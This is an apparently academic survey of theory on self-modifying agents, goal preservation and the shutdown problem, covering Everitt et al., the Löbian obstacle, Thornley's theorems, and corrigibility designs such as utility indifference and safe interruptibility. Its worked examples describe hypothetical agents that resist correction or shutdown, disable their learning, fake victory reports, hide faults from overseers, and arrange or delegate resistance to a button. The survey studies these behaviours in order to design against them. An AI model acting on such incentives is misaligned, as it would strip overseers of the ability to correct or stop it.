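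The framework's central results concern prediction and cooperation, and they don't establish a general tendency towards self-preservation. They affect the earlier conclusions about taking resources, because an agent's choice can be evidence about what a similar agent will do. In the previous section's single meeting without retaliation, taking was always the better choice. But if the AI believes that, whether it trades or takes, its neighbour will do the same with probability $q$, then with the same payoffs trading is worth $3q$ and taking is worth $q+5(1-q)$. Trading is therefore better when $q$ is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. An exact copy would always make the same choice, so the AI would trade with it even if no one could punish the AI for taking.

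## Does an agent that can rewrite itself keep its goals?

An agent that keeps its options open relies on its later self to choose well among them. In the section on hidden states, the robot with two levers averaged 2/3 by staying on if it could tell the levers apart. If it couldn't, it averaged only 1/2, the same as shutdown. A robot that can tell them apart but will have an unrelated goal by the time it chooses also averages only 1/2, as measured by its present goal. Tarsney's results about power don't cover this case because they assume that agents are certain their utilities won't change.

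Omohundro argued that intelligent agents would make sure they keep their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's later versions also pursue it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turns this argument into a theorem and shows which kinds of agent it does not cover.

### Choosing a move and a successor

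In their model, every action has two parts. One is a move in the world, such as a chess move. The other sets the policy the agent will use at the next step. In a second version of the model, the second part sets the next utility function instead, and the agent then follows a policy that is optimal for that function. An agent that chooses its current policy or utility function stays the same.

Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate what an agent could do to itself by allowing almost any change at any step in their model. If an agent with that much freedom makes no harmful changes, an agent with less freedom won't make them either.

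Changing policy is different from learning. A policy assigns an action to every possible history, so a chess program that improves with experience may be following a single policy throughout. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has accidentally changed its policy.

The agent starts with a utility function $u_1$, which scores each step between 0 and 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that $u_1$ captures what the designers want, so they use it to measure the agent's performance however the agent later modifies itself.

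### Three ways to value a change

Let $h$ be the history so far and $h'$ the history after the next action and percept. Let $u$ and $\pi$ be the agent's present utility function and policy, and let $u^+$ and $\pi^+$ be the ones that its action selects for the next step. The three kinds of agent value an action $a$ as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Hedonistic:}\quad Q(h,a) &= \mathbb{E}\big[u^{+}(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}(h')\big]\\
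\text{Ignorant:}\quad Q(h,a) &= \mathbb{E}\big[u(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}(h')\big]\\
\text{Realistic:}\quad Q(h,a) &= \mathbb{E}\big[u(h') + \gamma V^{\pi^{+}}(h')\big]
\end{aligned}$$

$V^{\pi}(h')$ is the value of following policy $\pi$ from $h'$ onward, calculated by the same rule. The hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have by then. The ignorant agent scores everything with its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but accounts for the fact that the new policy will choose its actions.

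Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on whether its move was legal and whether anyone has just won. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that changes its utility function to "always 1". Suppose that the agent scores 0.5 per step on average while it is trying to win, and 0.05 once it no longer cares what it types. Suppose also that it can make one last good move while it rewrites its goal. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the two choices have these values:

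| Agent | Keep the goal | Rewrite it to "always 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.95 |

The realistic agent expects 0.5 from the last good move, and then 0.05 per step, which adds $0.9 \times 0.05 \times 10 = 0.45$.

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal in any environment. No step can score more than 1, so no plan can be worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 here. A plan that sets the goal to "always 1" and leaves it there reaches this maximum. The same is true of a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts how it will behave after the change, because the problem is how it scores the future.

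As with AIXI, what such an agent does next depends on the value it assigns to being off. If "always 1" also applies after shutdown, the agent has no reason to resist, but if the scoring stops at shutdown, its only remaining goal is to stay on. Everitt and colleagues mention both possibilities and regard the agent that only tries to survive as the worst case, but they don't work out when each one arises.

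The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification because its value calculation does not include $\pi^+$ or $u^+$. It assigns the same value to any two actions that make the same move in the world, even if they change the agent differently. It has no incentive to rewrite itself, but it may do so by accident, and its performance would then fall from 5 to 0.95. The dualistic agents of earlier sections will usually be ignorant in this sense.

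Suppose the realistic agent's current policy is optimal by $u_1$, and the agent is considering a successor that would act worse by $u_1$ after some percept. It could instead take the same action in the world and keep its current policy, which would be at least as good after every percept and strictly better after that one. Every percept has positive probability in the model, so choosing the worse successor has a lower expected value, and an optimal policy doesn't choose it. Any successor the agent does choose is therefore also optimal by $u_1$, and the same argument applies to that successor's own successor, and so on.

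A realistic agent can still change itself, for example by rewriting its code to run faster or switching between two equally good openings. The theorem guarantees only that every change leaves its later choices as good as before, judged by its original goal. Hibbard showed earlier that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, but this is also true for ignorant agents, so the result offers little protection.

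### What the guarantee requires

The agent has to know what each action does to it. If the realistic chess agent doesn't know that a certain string of text rewrites its goal, it may type that string for some other reason, and is then no safer than an ignorant agent. Everitt and colleagues name this knowledge requirement as the first condition that later work should relax.

The theorem also assumes modification-independence, which means that the agent's utility and its beliefs about what will happen in the world depend on its self-modifications only through its actions. The assumption fails if anyone can read the agent's code and react to it. Suppose the tournament organisers will inspect the chess agent after this move and switch it off if its goal is still to win. Keeping the goal is then worth only 0.5. If the agent adopts another goal that passes the inspection and produces half as good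 a score, it can expect $0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.25 \times 10 = 2.75$. A realistic agent would therefore give up its current goal, because it expects a higher score by that goal if it does.

A designer could deliberately break modification-independence by making the utility function penalize every self-modification. Everitt and colleagues' theorem makes this unnecessary, which they see as an advantage because such a penalty would also rule out useful self-modifications, and a penalty that allows only the useful ones is hard to write.

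The guarantee is also limited to histories that the agent's own choices can lead to. A successor that never opens with the queen's pawn could contain terrible instructions for every position that follows that opening. These instructions don't lower expected utility, so the realistic agent has no reason to reject the successor. But if a technician enters the opening move by hand, the successor will follow them. The model leaves out this kind of interference, as well as anyone changing the agent's goal from outside.

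The agent also has to discount the future consistently. Suppose it multiplies a reward by 1 if it comes today, 0.5 if it comes tomorrow, 0.2 in ten days and 0.18 in eleven days. It would rather have a reward of 3 in eleven days than 2 in ten, since 0.54 is more than 0.4. But when the tenth day arrives, it will prefer 2 that day to 3 a day later. By its present standards its future self will choose badly, so it has a reason to rewrite itself now. This conflict doesn't arise with a constant discount factor $\gamma$, as in the earlier sections.

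Finally, the theorem covers only changes to the agent itself. The realistic chess agent won't set its utility function to "always 1", but it might tamper with the chess program to make it report victories that never happened.

### Why a realistic agent resists correction

To a realistic agent, a repair can look the same as damage. Suppose the designers of the chess agent realise that they wanted it to teach children and not to beat them. They propose a new goal under which it would often lose on purpose and score 0.1 per step. By $u_1$, accepting the new goal is worth $0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 10 = 1.4$, and refusing it is worth 5. The agent compares these numbers in exactly the way it compared the values of keeping and rewriting its goal when it found the bug. Nothing in the calculation records that the designers now think $u_1$ was a mistake. The theorem that makes the agent safe when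 $u_1$ is right therefore makes it stubborn when $u_1$ is wrong. (The next section covers goals built to accept such changes.)

The same reasoning can lead an agent to disable its own learning. Suppose a robot's goal is to serve coffee, but a learning rule will change that goal to serving tea if customers complain. Serving tea is worth nothing under the robot's current goal, so it does better by deleting the rule. Everitt and colleagues warn that realistic agents will have an incentive to make themselves non-learning wherever learning works by changing the utility function.

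In the off-switch game, the robot's goal is always to do what the human wants, and only its beliefs about what she wants change. If the coffee robot's goal is to serve whichever drink customers prefer, and it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that they prefer coffee, then finding out which they prefer raises its chance of serving the right drink from 70 to 100 per cent. It therefore has a reason to keep learning about their preferences, although it would still resist any attempt to replace the goal of serving what they prefer.

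Self-modification also puts exploration at risk. Designers often make a learning agent try random actions from time to time, in case its model of the world is wrong. If the chess agent types a random string at one step in ten, and such strings score 0.05 where a good move scores 0.5, the habit lowers its expected total of 5 by $0.1 \times 0.45 \times 10 = 0.45$. Exploring may be well worth this loss if the model is badly wrong. But the agent uses that same model to estimate the value of exploring, so it may see only the loss and remove the habit.

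Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, describe a less visible version of this problem. In one example, a system learns from both task reward and human correction, but gradually edits its learning rule until correction has almost no weight. It still performs its task well and appears to accept feedback, but the feedback barely changes what it learns. Tests of its present behaviour could miss this. Wang and colleagues argue that a self-modifying system is safe only if it remains teachable, meaning it can still learn from corrections after any sequence of changes it is allowed to make.

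Wang and colleagues hypothesize that agents face pressure to become less teachable. The argument about realistic agents supports this in one kind of case, where the agent foresees that a correction would lower its score by its present goal. The hypothesis also includes systems that lose the ability to learn as a side effect of improving at their task, with no motive to resist anyone. The theorem does not cover those systems, because it assumes that agents foresee all the effects of their changes.

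### Trusting a successor that reasons equally well

The agents in these theorems can calculate the exact value of every possible successor, which a real agent can't do, especially when the successor is more capable than it is. The real agent would have to trust the successor's reasoning without checking each decision, just as a weak chess player can be confident that a grandmaster will win without being able to predict her moves.

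One strict standard of trust is proof. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal theory $T$, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. *Tiling Agents*, a short reference article, uses "tiling" for an agent that creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. To approve the successor without checking all its future actions one by one, the first agent has to prove in $T$ that the successor's proofs can be trusted. For every action $b$, it needs

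$$T \vdash \big(\text{if } T \text{ proves that } b \text{ is safe, then } b \text{ is safe}\big)$$

where $T \vdash$ means "$T$ proves that". This looks like a modest requirement. But Löb's theorem says that if $T$ proves such a statement about $b$, then $T$ also proves outright that $b$ is safe. An agent that could prove the statement for every action could therefore prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones, and its proofs would be useless as a test. If $T$ is reliable, the agent can't prove what it needs, and so it can't approve the successor. This is the Löbian obstacle, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described in 2013.

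The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, provided $T$ can prove that theory reliable. But then each successor must use a weaker theory than the one before. If an agent starts at level 5 of a hierarchy of theories, each of which can prove only the lower ones reliable, its descendants reach the bottom after five handovers. An agent that leaves its own program running until tomorrow faces the same problem, since tomorrow's agent is a successor of equal strength.

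The obstacle shows that one way of making sure a successor shares the agent's goals is too demanding. It doesn't give the agent a reason to want different goals. An agent can also fail by trusting its successor too easily. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day. If each day it leaves the job to the next day's agent, trusting that agent to get it done, the button is never pressed.

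It is unclear how much this obstacle matters in practice. One reader of *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, suggests in a comment that it matters for a system that improves every part of itself all the way to superintelligence. The reader would prefer to study systems whose learning algorithm has a fixed top level that governs everything below it. Such a system would never have to approve a replacement for that level, and its properties might be easier to prove. However, the designers would have to get the fixed level right at the start.

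### How small mistakes grow

The theorem about realistic agents also requires perfect choices. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens if the agent is only nearly perfect. They call an agent an $\varepsilon$-optimiser if its choice is never worth more than $\varepsilon$ less than the best one available. They prove that the expected value it has lost by step $t$, counted from that step onwards, is at most

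$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The proof is short. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the start, and this can't be more than $\varepsilon$. The second term is there because no agent can lose more than everything. If $\varepsilon$ is 0, nothing is ever lost, which gives back the theorem of Everitt and colleagues. (Tětek and colleagues add that this theorem holds only with probability 1, but since both papers give every percept a positive probability, that makes no difference at any particular step.)

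For any positive $\varepsilon$, the bound grows exponentially, and an example shows that an agent can come close to it. Suppose that action 1 always scores 1 and action 0 always scores 0. At each step, the agent's current policy takes an action and selects the next policy. The first 44 policies take action 1 and all later ones take action 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this lowers the total discounted score, measured from the start, by $0.9^{44} \times 10$, or about 0.097. An agent with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ may therefore accept the plan, and from step 45 onwards it would score 0 at every step instead of 1.

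This failure depends on the agent's ability to modify itself. If the first policy stayed in charge, it would take action 1 forever. If someone reinstalled it at step 45, the agent would behave well for another 44 steps. The first policy never makes a mistake of more than 0.1, but it passes control to a series of successors that make larger ones.

The decline can come sooner when the agent discounts more heavily. The table shows the first step at which an agent could be worthless, if its initial mistake is at most 1 per cent of the highest possible value.

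| Discount factor | First step at which everything can be lost |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 45 |
| 0.99 | 460 |

An agent can fail completely even sooner in unlikely circumstances. Suppose an alarm has a 1 per cent chance of sounding at the first step, and the agent plans to hand over to a useless policy if it does. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this plan lowers expected utility by only 0.09, so an agent with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ could adopt it and fail completely at the second step if the alarm sounds.

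How much is lost depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers care as little about the distant future as the discounting implies, they lose at most $\varepsilon$. But Tětek and colleagues think designers are more likely to use discounting because planning far ahead is too hard to compute. Then the designers care about step 45 as much as step 1, and the agent's calculation counts only a small part of the damage.

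Mistaken knowledge has a different effect from mistaken choices. An agent that chooses perfectly, but by a utility function that is wrong by up to 0.01 per step, loses at most 0.2 out of 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. If its utility function is right but its probabilities are off by up to 0.01 at each step, it loses at most about 1.65. Because the agent never changes into something it judges to be worse, these limits are the same at every step, but it also never repairs the original error.

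A loss that doesn't grow can still be very large. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 is indifferent between a score of 1 now and a score of 1 at every later step. If the correct discount factor is 0.99, the second option is worth 99, but the agent may choose the first, which is worth 1.

Tětek and colleagues prove what can happen in the worst case, and they say that not every such agent will do this badly. Real mistakes would often be smaller than the limit, and people might step in before the decline went far, which the model doesn't allow. Knowing about its own fallibility wouldn't clearly help the agent, since its reasoning about that would be subject to the same errors. They also keep the dualistic assumption that self-modification happens through special actions. An embedded agent has no clear boundary with its environment, so there may be no way to define which of its actions count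 as self-modification.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a research note, finds that an error in an agent's knowledge of its own future choice carries through to the final result without growing. This finding concerns how much the agent could gain or lose as judged at the moment of choosing, so it doesn't conflict with the example with 44 good policies, where the mistake was also less than 0.1 at that moment.

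### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

The realistic agent reaches all of its conclusions by judging the future by its present goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. It only requires the agent to take suitable means to whatever goals it has. Before the agent abandons a goal, it hasn't yet failed at anything, and afterward it no longer needs to pursue that goal. So, they argue, the agent never neglects a required means to a goal while it holds that goal.

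They don't predict that agents will drop their goals, and they accept that keeping a goal usually makes it more likely to be achieved. A person might also have moral reasons to keep a goal, or be worse off without it. But the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to hold for all kinds of agents, including those without moral beliefs or well-being.

A critic in the online discussion of the paper simplified one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. Southan and colleagues say she isn't irrational if she leaves the button alone, because on the second day she no longer wants a blue wall. The critic answers that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall then and can see that keeping this goal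 is necessary to achieve it.

Southan and colleagues anticipated an objection like this. They answer that an agent can rationally set herself up to fail at a goal she won't have when the failure comes, because she never fails at a goal while she has it. But as the critic says, neglecting the necessary means to a goal makes someone irrational in this sense, whether or not she ever counts as failing. That seems right, and it is the best reply to the objection.

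Writing down how Marian might score her options on the first day makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose she has a 90 per cent chance of finishing the wall if she keeps her goal.

| What Marian counts | Keep the goal | Let it go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if the wall ends up blue | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 for achieving a goal she still holds | 0.9 | 0 |
| −1 for failing at a goal she still holds | −0.1 | 0 |

Only the last way of scoring makes it acceptable to let the goal go, and it favours giving up any goal she might fail to achieve, rather than leaving her indifferent. Another participant in the discussion argued that agents that score each future moment by whatever goal they will have then would want to switch to very easy goals immediately, as the hedonistic chess agent does. Southan replied that the paper doesn't assume that kind of scoring, and that abandoning a goal only has to leave nothing unsatisfied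 and doesn't have to satisfy anything.

This reply isn't enough for an agent that maximises expected utility. Such an agent decides whether to press the button using its present utility function, which ranks a future with a blue wall above one without. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes the usual argument that such an agent will never choose an action it foresees will alter its utility function. The tournament inspection example showed that "never" is too strong, but the agent does need a reason that counts under its present function.

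The objection is stronger against the broader claim that anything we could call a goal gives an agent a reason to preserve it. Southan counts any goal that an agent pursues for its own sake as a final goal, even if the agent doesn't mind losing it. The participant who raised the point about easy goals accepted that such goals might be possible, but still expected AI systems to care about their future goals, because people do, because present systems seem to, and because nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan found this plausible, but it is a prediction about the systems people are likely to build, which is narrower than a claim about all rational agents.

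Short-sighted agents are an exception. If $\gamma$ is 0, the realistic agent's formula gives no weight to anything its successor does, so the agent is indifferent to its successor's goal. A participant in the discussion pointed out that planning even two steps ahead usually restores the incentive to preserve the goal, but not every part of it. Suppose an agent wants to make paperclips without killing anyone, and plans to collect materials at the first step and make paperclips at the second. If killing someone wouldn't produce more paperclips at the second step, the agent loses nothing within its two-step plan by deleting the rule against killing.

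## Do designs that make an agent accept shutdown work in every model?

A realistic agent judges every proposed change by its current goal, so it usually has a reason to resist correction. To remove that reason, designers need to know which features of the agent produce it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) lists six that are enough to produce it.

### Six conditions for interfering with the button

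Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. These actions affect only the probability of a press, not what the agent can expect after a press or without one.

The theorem applies to an agent that meets these conditions:

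1. Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what other options it has.
2. It predicts what would happen at the next step after each action, and uses those predictions to choose now.
3. It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to interfere with the button.
4. If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind probability moving from one to the other.
5. Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
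6. It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y to a lower one.

Such an agent will always try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one to what it expects after one, and will always try to cause a press if it has the opposite preference. In the proof, the three actions differ only in how likely they make each of these two prospects. Suppose the agent prefers no press, and the chance of a press is 50 per cent if it leaves the button alone and 10 per cent if it tries to prevent the press. Trying to prevent it raises the chance of the preferred prospect from 50 to 90 per cent, so by the sixth condition the agent does so.

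A critic in the online discussion of *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems* pointed out that nobody wants an agent to keep the probability of shutdown constant in every situation. For example, a robot that makes better coffee also makes people less likely to switch it off. Thornley agreed but replied that the theorem covers only situations where the agent can influence only that probability.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed, but Thornley's Second Theorem shows that a useful agent will rarely lack such a preference. It assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that the agent either prefers one of any two prospects or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose an agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts in a short life or a long one, and always prefers more facts when the lives are equally long. There are 36 ways to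 pair a short life with a long one. The agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of them, because adding a fact to either life breaks a tie. In the other 30, it has a reason to prevent or cause shutdown.

An agent usually has to give something up to interfere with its shutdown button, but a patient agent may do so anyway. If an agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and a day without discoveries is worth nothing to it, it will give up today's 50 facts to avoid being off tomorrow. Thornley's Third Theorem generalises this trade. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to influence whether the button is pressed, and patience is also part of what makes an agent useful.

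The third condition looks like the easiest to break, since designers could train an agent to dislike interfering. Thornley doubts this would be reliable. An agent that has learned not to block someone's way to the button may still build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. Its dislike might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity.

### Does a request change the agent's preference?

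Thornley's agent decides what to do about the shutdown button before anyone asks it to shut down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that a request could change the agent's preference. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks but drops them when he asks.

A request could have this effect in two ways. It could be evidence that staying on would lead to disaster, which is how uncertainty about human preferences produced deference in the off-switch game. Benavoli and colleagues make this connection explicit by attaching a shutdown instruction to every act in their assistance game. When the request works as evidence, the theorem still applies, but the agent now prefers the prospect in which the button is pressed. Alternatively, the agent might care about obeying people, so it would mind interfering with the button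 after a request, which breaks the third condition.

An agent that values obeying shutdown requests may still try to prevent them. Suppose it values working without interruption at 10, obeying a shutdown request at 6, and ignoring one at 2. It obeys once someone asks, but it has a reason to stop people from asking, perhaps by hiding whatever would worry them. Thorstad's statement of the problem requires that agents don't try to prevent requests, so the agent must also care about people's reasons for asking, or about their ability to ask.

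Thorstad's broader objection is harder to answer. Arguments about existential risk depend on agents that would continue towards a catastrophe after people had emphatically told them to stop. The theorem assumes a preference for staying on and doesn't show that an agent would still have it in those circumstances. Thorstad accepts that agents may not always do what we want, but regards this much greater indifference to people as a separate claim that needs its own defence. That seems right, so the designs below are best understood as safeguards in case an agent's goal turns out badly.

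### Four ways to remove the incentive

Garber and colleagues showed that when an agent defers to people because it is uncertain about what they want, its deference depends on what each side knows. The following designs don't rely on that uncertainty.

#### Utility indifference

In a 2015 paper called *Corrigibility*, Soares and colleagues examined the problem of writing a utility function for an agent that accepts correction. One approach, which Armstrong proposed, is to add a correcting term that makes the agent indifferent to the button. The agent has one goal while the button is unpressed and another after a press, which *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* calls the on-goal and the off-goal. If $U_{\text{on}}$ and $U_{\text{off}}$ are their utilities, the term added after a press is

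$$c(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{on}} \mid a, \text{no press}] - \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{off}} \mid a, \text{press}]$$

where $a$ is the action the agent took beforehand. Whether or not anyone presses the button, the agent then expects $\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{on}} \mid a, \text{no press}]$, so the probability of a press drops out of its decision. It chooses as though it were certain that nobody would press. After a press, $c(a)$ is a fixed number, and the agent does whatever is best for the off-goal.

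With a discount factor of 0.9, the coffee robot from the first section valued leaving the switch alone at 5.3 and cutting the wire at 9. With the correcting term, leaving the switch alone is worth 10, the value of delivering coffee forever, and cutting the wire is still worth 9, so the robot leaves the switch alone. Thornley notes that this design breaks the first of his six conditions.

#### Safe interruptibility

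Orseau and Armstrong (2016) proposed a design for an agent that learns by trial and error. When an operator interrupts the agent, a separate rule overrides its choice of action, so stopping it isn't difficult. The danger is that it will learn to avoid situations where people interrupt it. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) explain in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a learner is safely interruptible if the policy it learns would eventually be optimal in a world where the interruptions had stopped.

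Q-learning, a standard algorithm, has this property if the agent explores enough. It keeps an estimate $Q(x,a)$ of the value of each action $a$ in each state $x$. After receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $y$, it updates the estimate by

$$Q(x,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(x,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(y,a')\big]$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The update uses the best next action, even if an operator forces the agent to take a different one.

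Suppose a robot can take a short route past an operator, who sends it back to its charger half the time, or a longer route without an operator. On the short route, continuing past the operator is worth 10 and going back is worth 4. The longer route leads to a position worth 8. Q-learning values the position on the short route at 10, so the robot keeps using that route. SARSA, which updates on the action the agent actually takes next, values that position at 7 on average, so the robot learns to avoid the operator.

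The guarantee requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so it can't obey every interruption from the start. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that it is enough for the agent to ignore an interruption at step $t$ with probability $c'/\log t$. With $c' = 1$, it would still ignore about 7 per cent of interruptions after a million steps. They designed this schedule for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and expect that schedules in which the probability falls faster would work in practice. Their model assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other, which excludes permanent shutdown.

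#### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, drops the assumption that preferences are complete. His agent has Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). It has preferences between possible lives, or trajectories, that end in shutdown after the same number of steps, but none between lives of different lengths, however much either one is improved.

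"No preference" here means that the agent chooses at random. Choosing at random would be a poor way to decide whether to resist shutdown, but a competent agent is never certain how long it will last, so it chooses between actions that make each lifespan more or less likely. Thornley argues that an agent with no preference between outcomes won't give anything up to shift probability between them. If you don't mind which flavour of ice cream you get from a prize wheel, you won't bribe the seller to bias it. The agent therefore won't give anything up to make one lifespan more likely than another, a property he calls Neutrality.

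His example is an agent that wants paperclips and can allow or resist shutdown.

| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips in the shorter life | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips in the longer life | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of the longer life | 10% | 90% |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the actions separately for each length, finds that allowing shutdown is better at both, and allows it. Thornley proves that a neutral agent never resists if every way of resisting has an alternative that allows shutdown, is at least as good at every length and is better at one or more. He thinks such an alternative almost always exists, because resisting uses time and energy.

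The proof concerns preferences over lotteries and doesn't require a fully observed world, but training relies on partial observability. Designers give the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length and prevent it from seeing or remembering its earlier choices. If it could remember them, it could alternate between lengths instead of choosing at random.

#### The corrigibility transformation

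Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts with almost any goal and changes how it rewards actions. The agent first gains the ability to refuse updates to its goal, including shutdown, at no cost. The new goal then rewards each action according to how well it would serve the original goal if the agent refused updates, and adds a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting them:

$$R_C(s, a, \text{accept}) = Q_G(s, a, \text{refuse}) + \delta, \qquad R_C(s, a, \text{refuse}) = Q_G(s, a, \text{refuse})$$

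Here $Q_G$ is the value of an action under the original goal $G$. The agent considers only this immediate reward, which it receives after choosing an action but before carrying it out.

For the coffee robot, with $\delta = 0.5$, the rewards are:

| Action this minute | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the wire, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the wire, accept shutdown | 9.1 | 10.5 |
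| Cut the wire, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Cut the wire, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.5 |

The calculation of 9.1 assumes that if nobody presses the switch this minute, the robot refuses shutdown from then on. Once the robot can refuse without losing anything, cutting the wire wastes a minute. The bonus then makes accepting shutdown better than refusing it.

Hudson proves that the new goal never gives the agent a reason to avoid updates sent through designated channels. Until someone requests an update, the agent also performs as well by the original goal as an agent that kept that goal. The proof is for an MDP whose state includes the agent's goal. It requires that the original goal place no value on the agent having it, and that the world respond to an action in the same way whichever of the two goals the agent has.

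### When information is hidden

A correcting term can give the agent a new reason to interfere with the shutdown button. Suppose an agent is about to learn whether its work will be worth 10 or 2, with equal probability. If button presses are unrelated to the news, the work is worth 6 on average when nobody presses the button. If the agent can arrange for someone to press the button whenever the news is bad, the work is always worth 10 when nobody presses it. Utility indifference counts only the cases without a press, so the agent gains 4 by making the arrangement. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news.

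Neutral agents can also build something that resists shutdown for them. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent has earned $2 and is waiting for news. If the news is bad, it earns nothing more and shuts down at step 4. If the news is good, there is an 80 per cent chance that people shut it down at step 3, and otherwise it earns another $3 before shutting down at step 4. Before it hears the news, the agent can build a robot that will resist on its behalf if the news is good, which cuts the chance of shutdown at step 3 to 20 per cent. The robot raises average earnings in lives that last until step 4 from $2.50 to $3.33 and doesn't change earnings in shorter lives, so the agent builds it if it is free.

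Thornley replies that building such a robot costs something. If the agent weights the two lengths equally, a cost of more than about 42 cents would stop it from building one here. He also expects the cheapest method to be easy for people to notice. Once the news has arrived, the agent won't pay to resist.

Surviving can also be evidence of a hidden fact. Suppose the paperclip agent thinks that if it resists and survives, it must be powerful enough to make 10 paperclips at the next step. In the longer life, resisting is then worth 10 and allowing shutdown is worth 3, and Neutrality no longer determines the choice. If the agent gives the two lengths equal weight and adds their values, it resists. Thornley answers that surviving after feeble resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put little effort into resisting and would probably fail.

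The corrigibility transformation avoids the problem of managing the news because it uses what would happen if the agent refused an update, and the agent learns nothing about its work from refusing. The agent in the example still expects 6, whatever arrangement it makes about the button. Hudson's theorem extends to a POMDP if the agent can observe its own goal, since its beliefs about everything else can be included in the state. The safe interruptibility results assume full observation.

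If a robot notices a fault that would make the human want to switch it off, none of these designs in itself gives it a reason to tell her. Hudson notes that the transformation doesn't actively discourage the robot from preventing updates when it loses nothing by doing so, and it may lose nothing by staying silent. The robot's original goal would have to make it keep people informed.

### When several agents learn together

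Safe interruptibility can fail when agents learn from each other. In El Mhamdi and colleagues' example, Adam's self-driving car is in front of Bob's on a narrow road. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car learns to follow closely, despite a small penalty for doing so. Adam can still control his car but no longer dares to brake, even when there is snow on the road.

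The usual definition of safe interruptibility depends on an optimal policy, but in a group of agents, each one's best policy depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore require instead that interruptions leave every agent free to keep exploring and do not change what an agent learns from a given action in a given state.

Joint-action learners meet this requirement if they explore enough and use a learning rule, such as Q-learning, that doesn't depend on interruptions. These learners observe what every agent does and learn a value for each combination of actions. Independent learners, which learn values only for their own actions, don't meet the requirement.

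Suppose two robots each choose 0 or 1, and both get a reward of 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Robot B plays 0 in 90 per cent of rounds, so robot A learns that 0 is worth 0.9 and 1 is worth 0.1. Someone then forces B to play 1 in half the rounds. If A is an independent learner, its estimates move to 0.45 for 0 and 0.55 for 1, and it switches to 1. If A is a joint-action learner, its estimates stay at 1 for matching and 0 for not matching, however often B is interrupted.

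But a joint-action learner also has to choose an action, and if it predicts B's next move from B's past behaviour, the interruptions still affect that choice. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge this and say the definition should then cover everything the policy depends on.

Independent learners can meet the requirement if every agent receives a signal whenever any agent is interrupted, and ignores those steps when learning. The interruptions must depend only on the state and the actions, not on the outcome. If an operator marked steps as interrupted only when they led to a particular room, the agents would discard all of those steps and conclude that nobody could reach the room.

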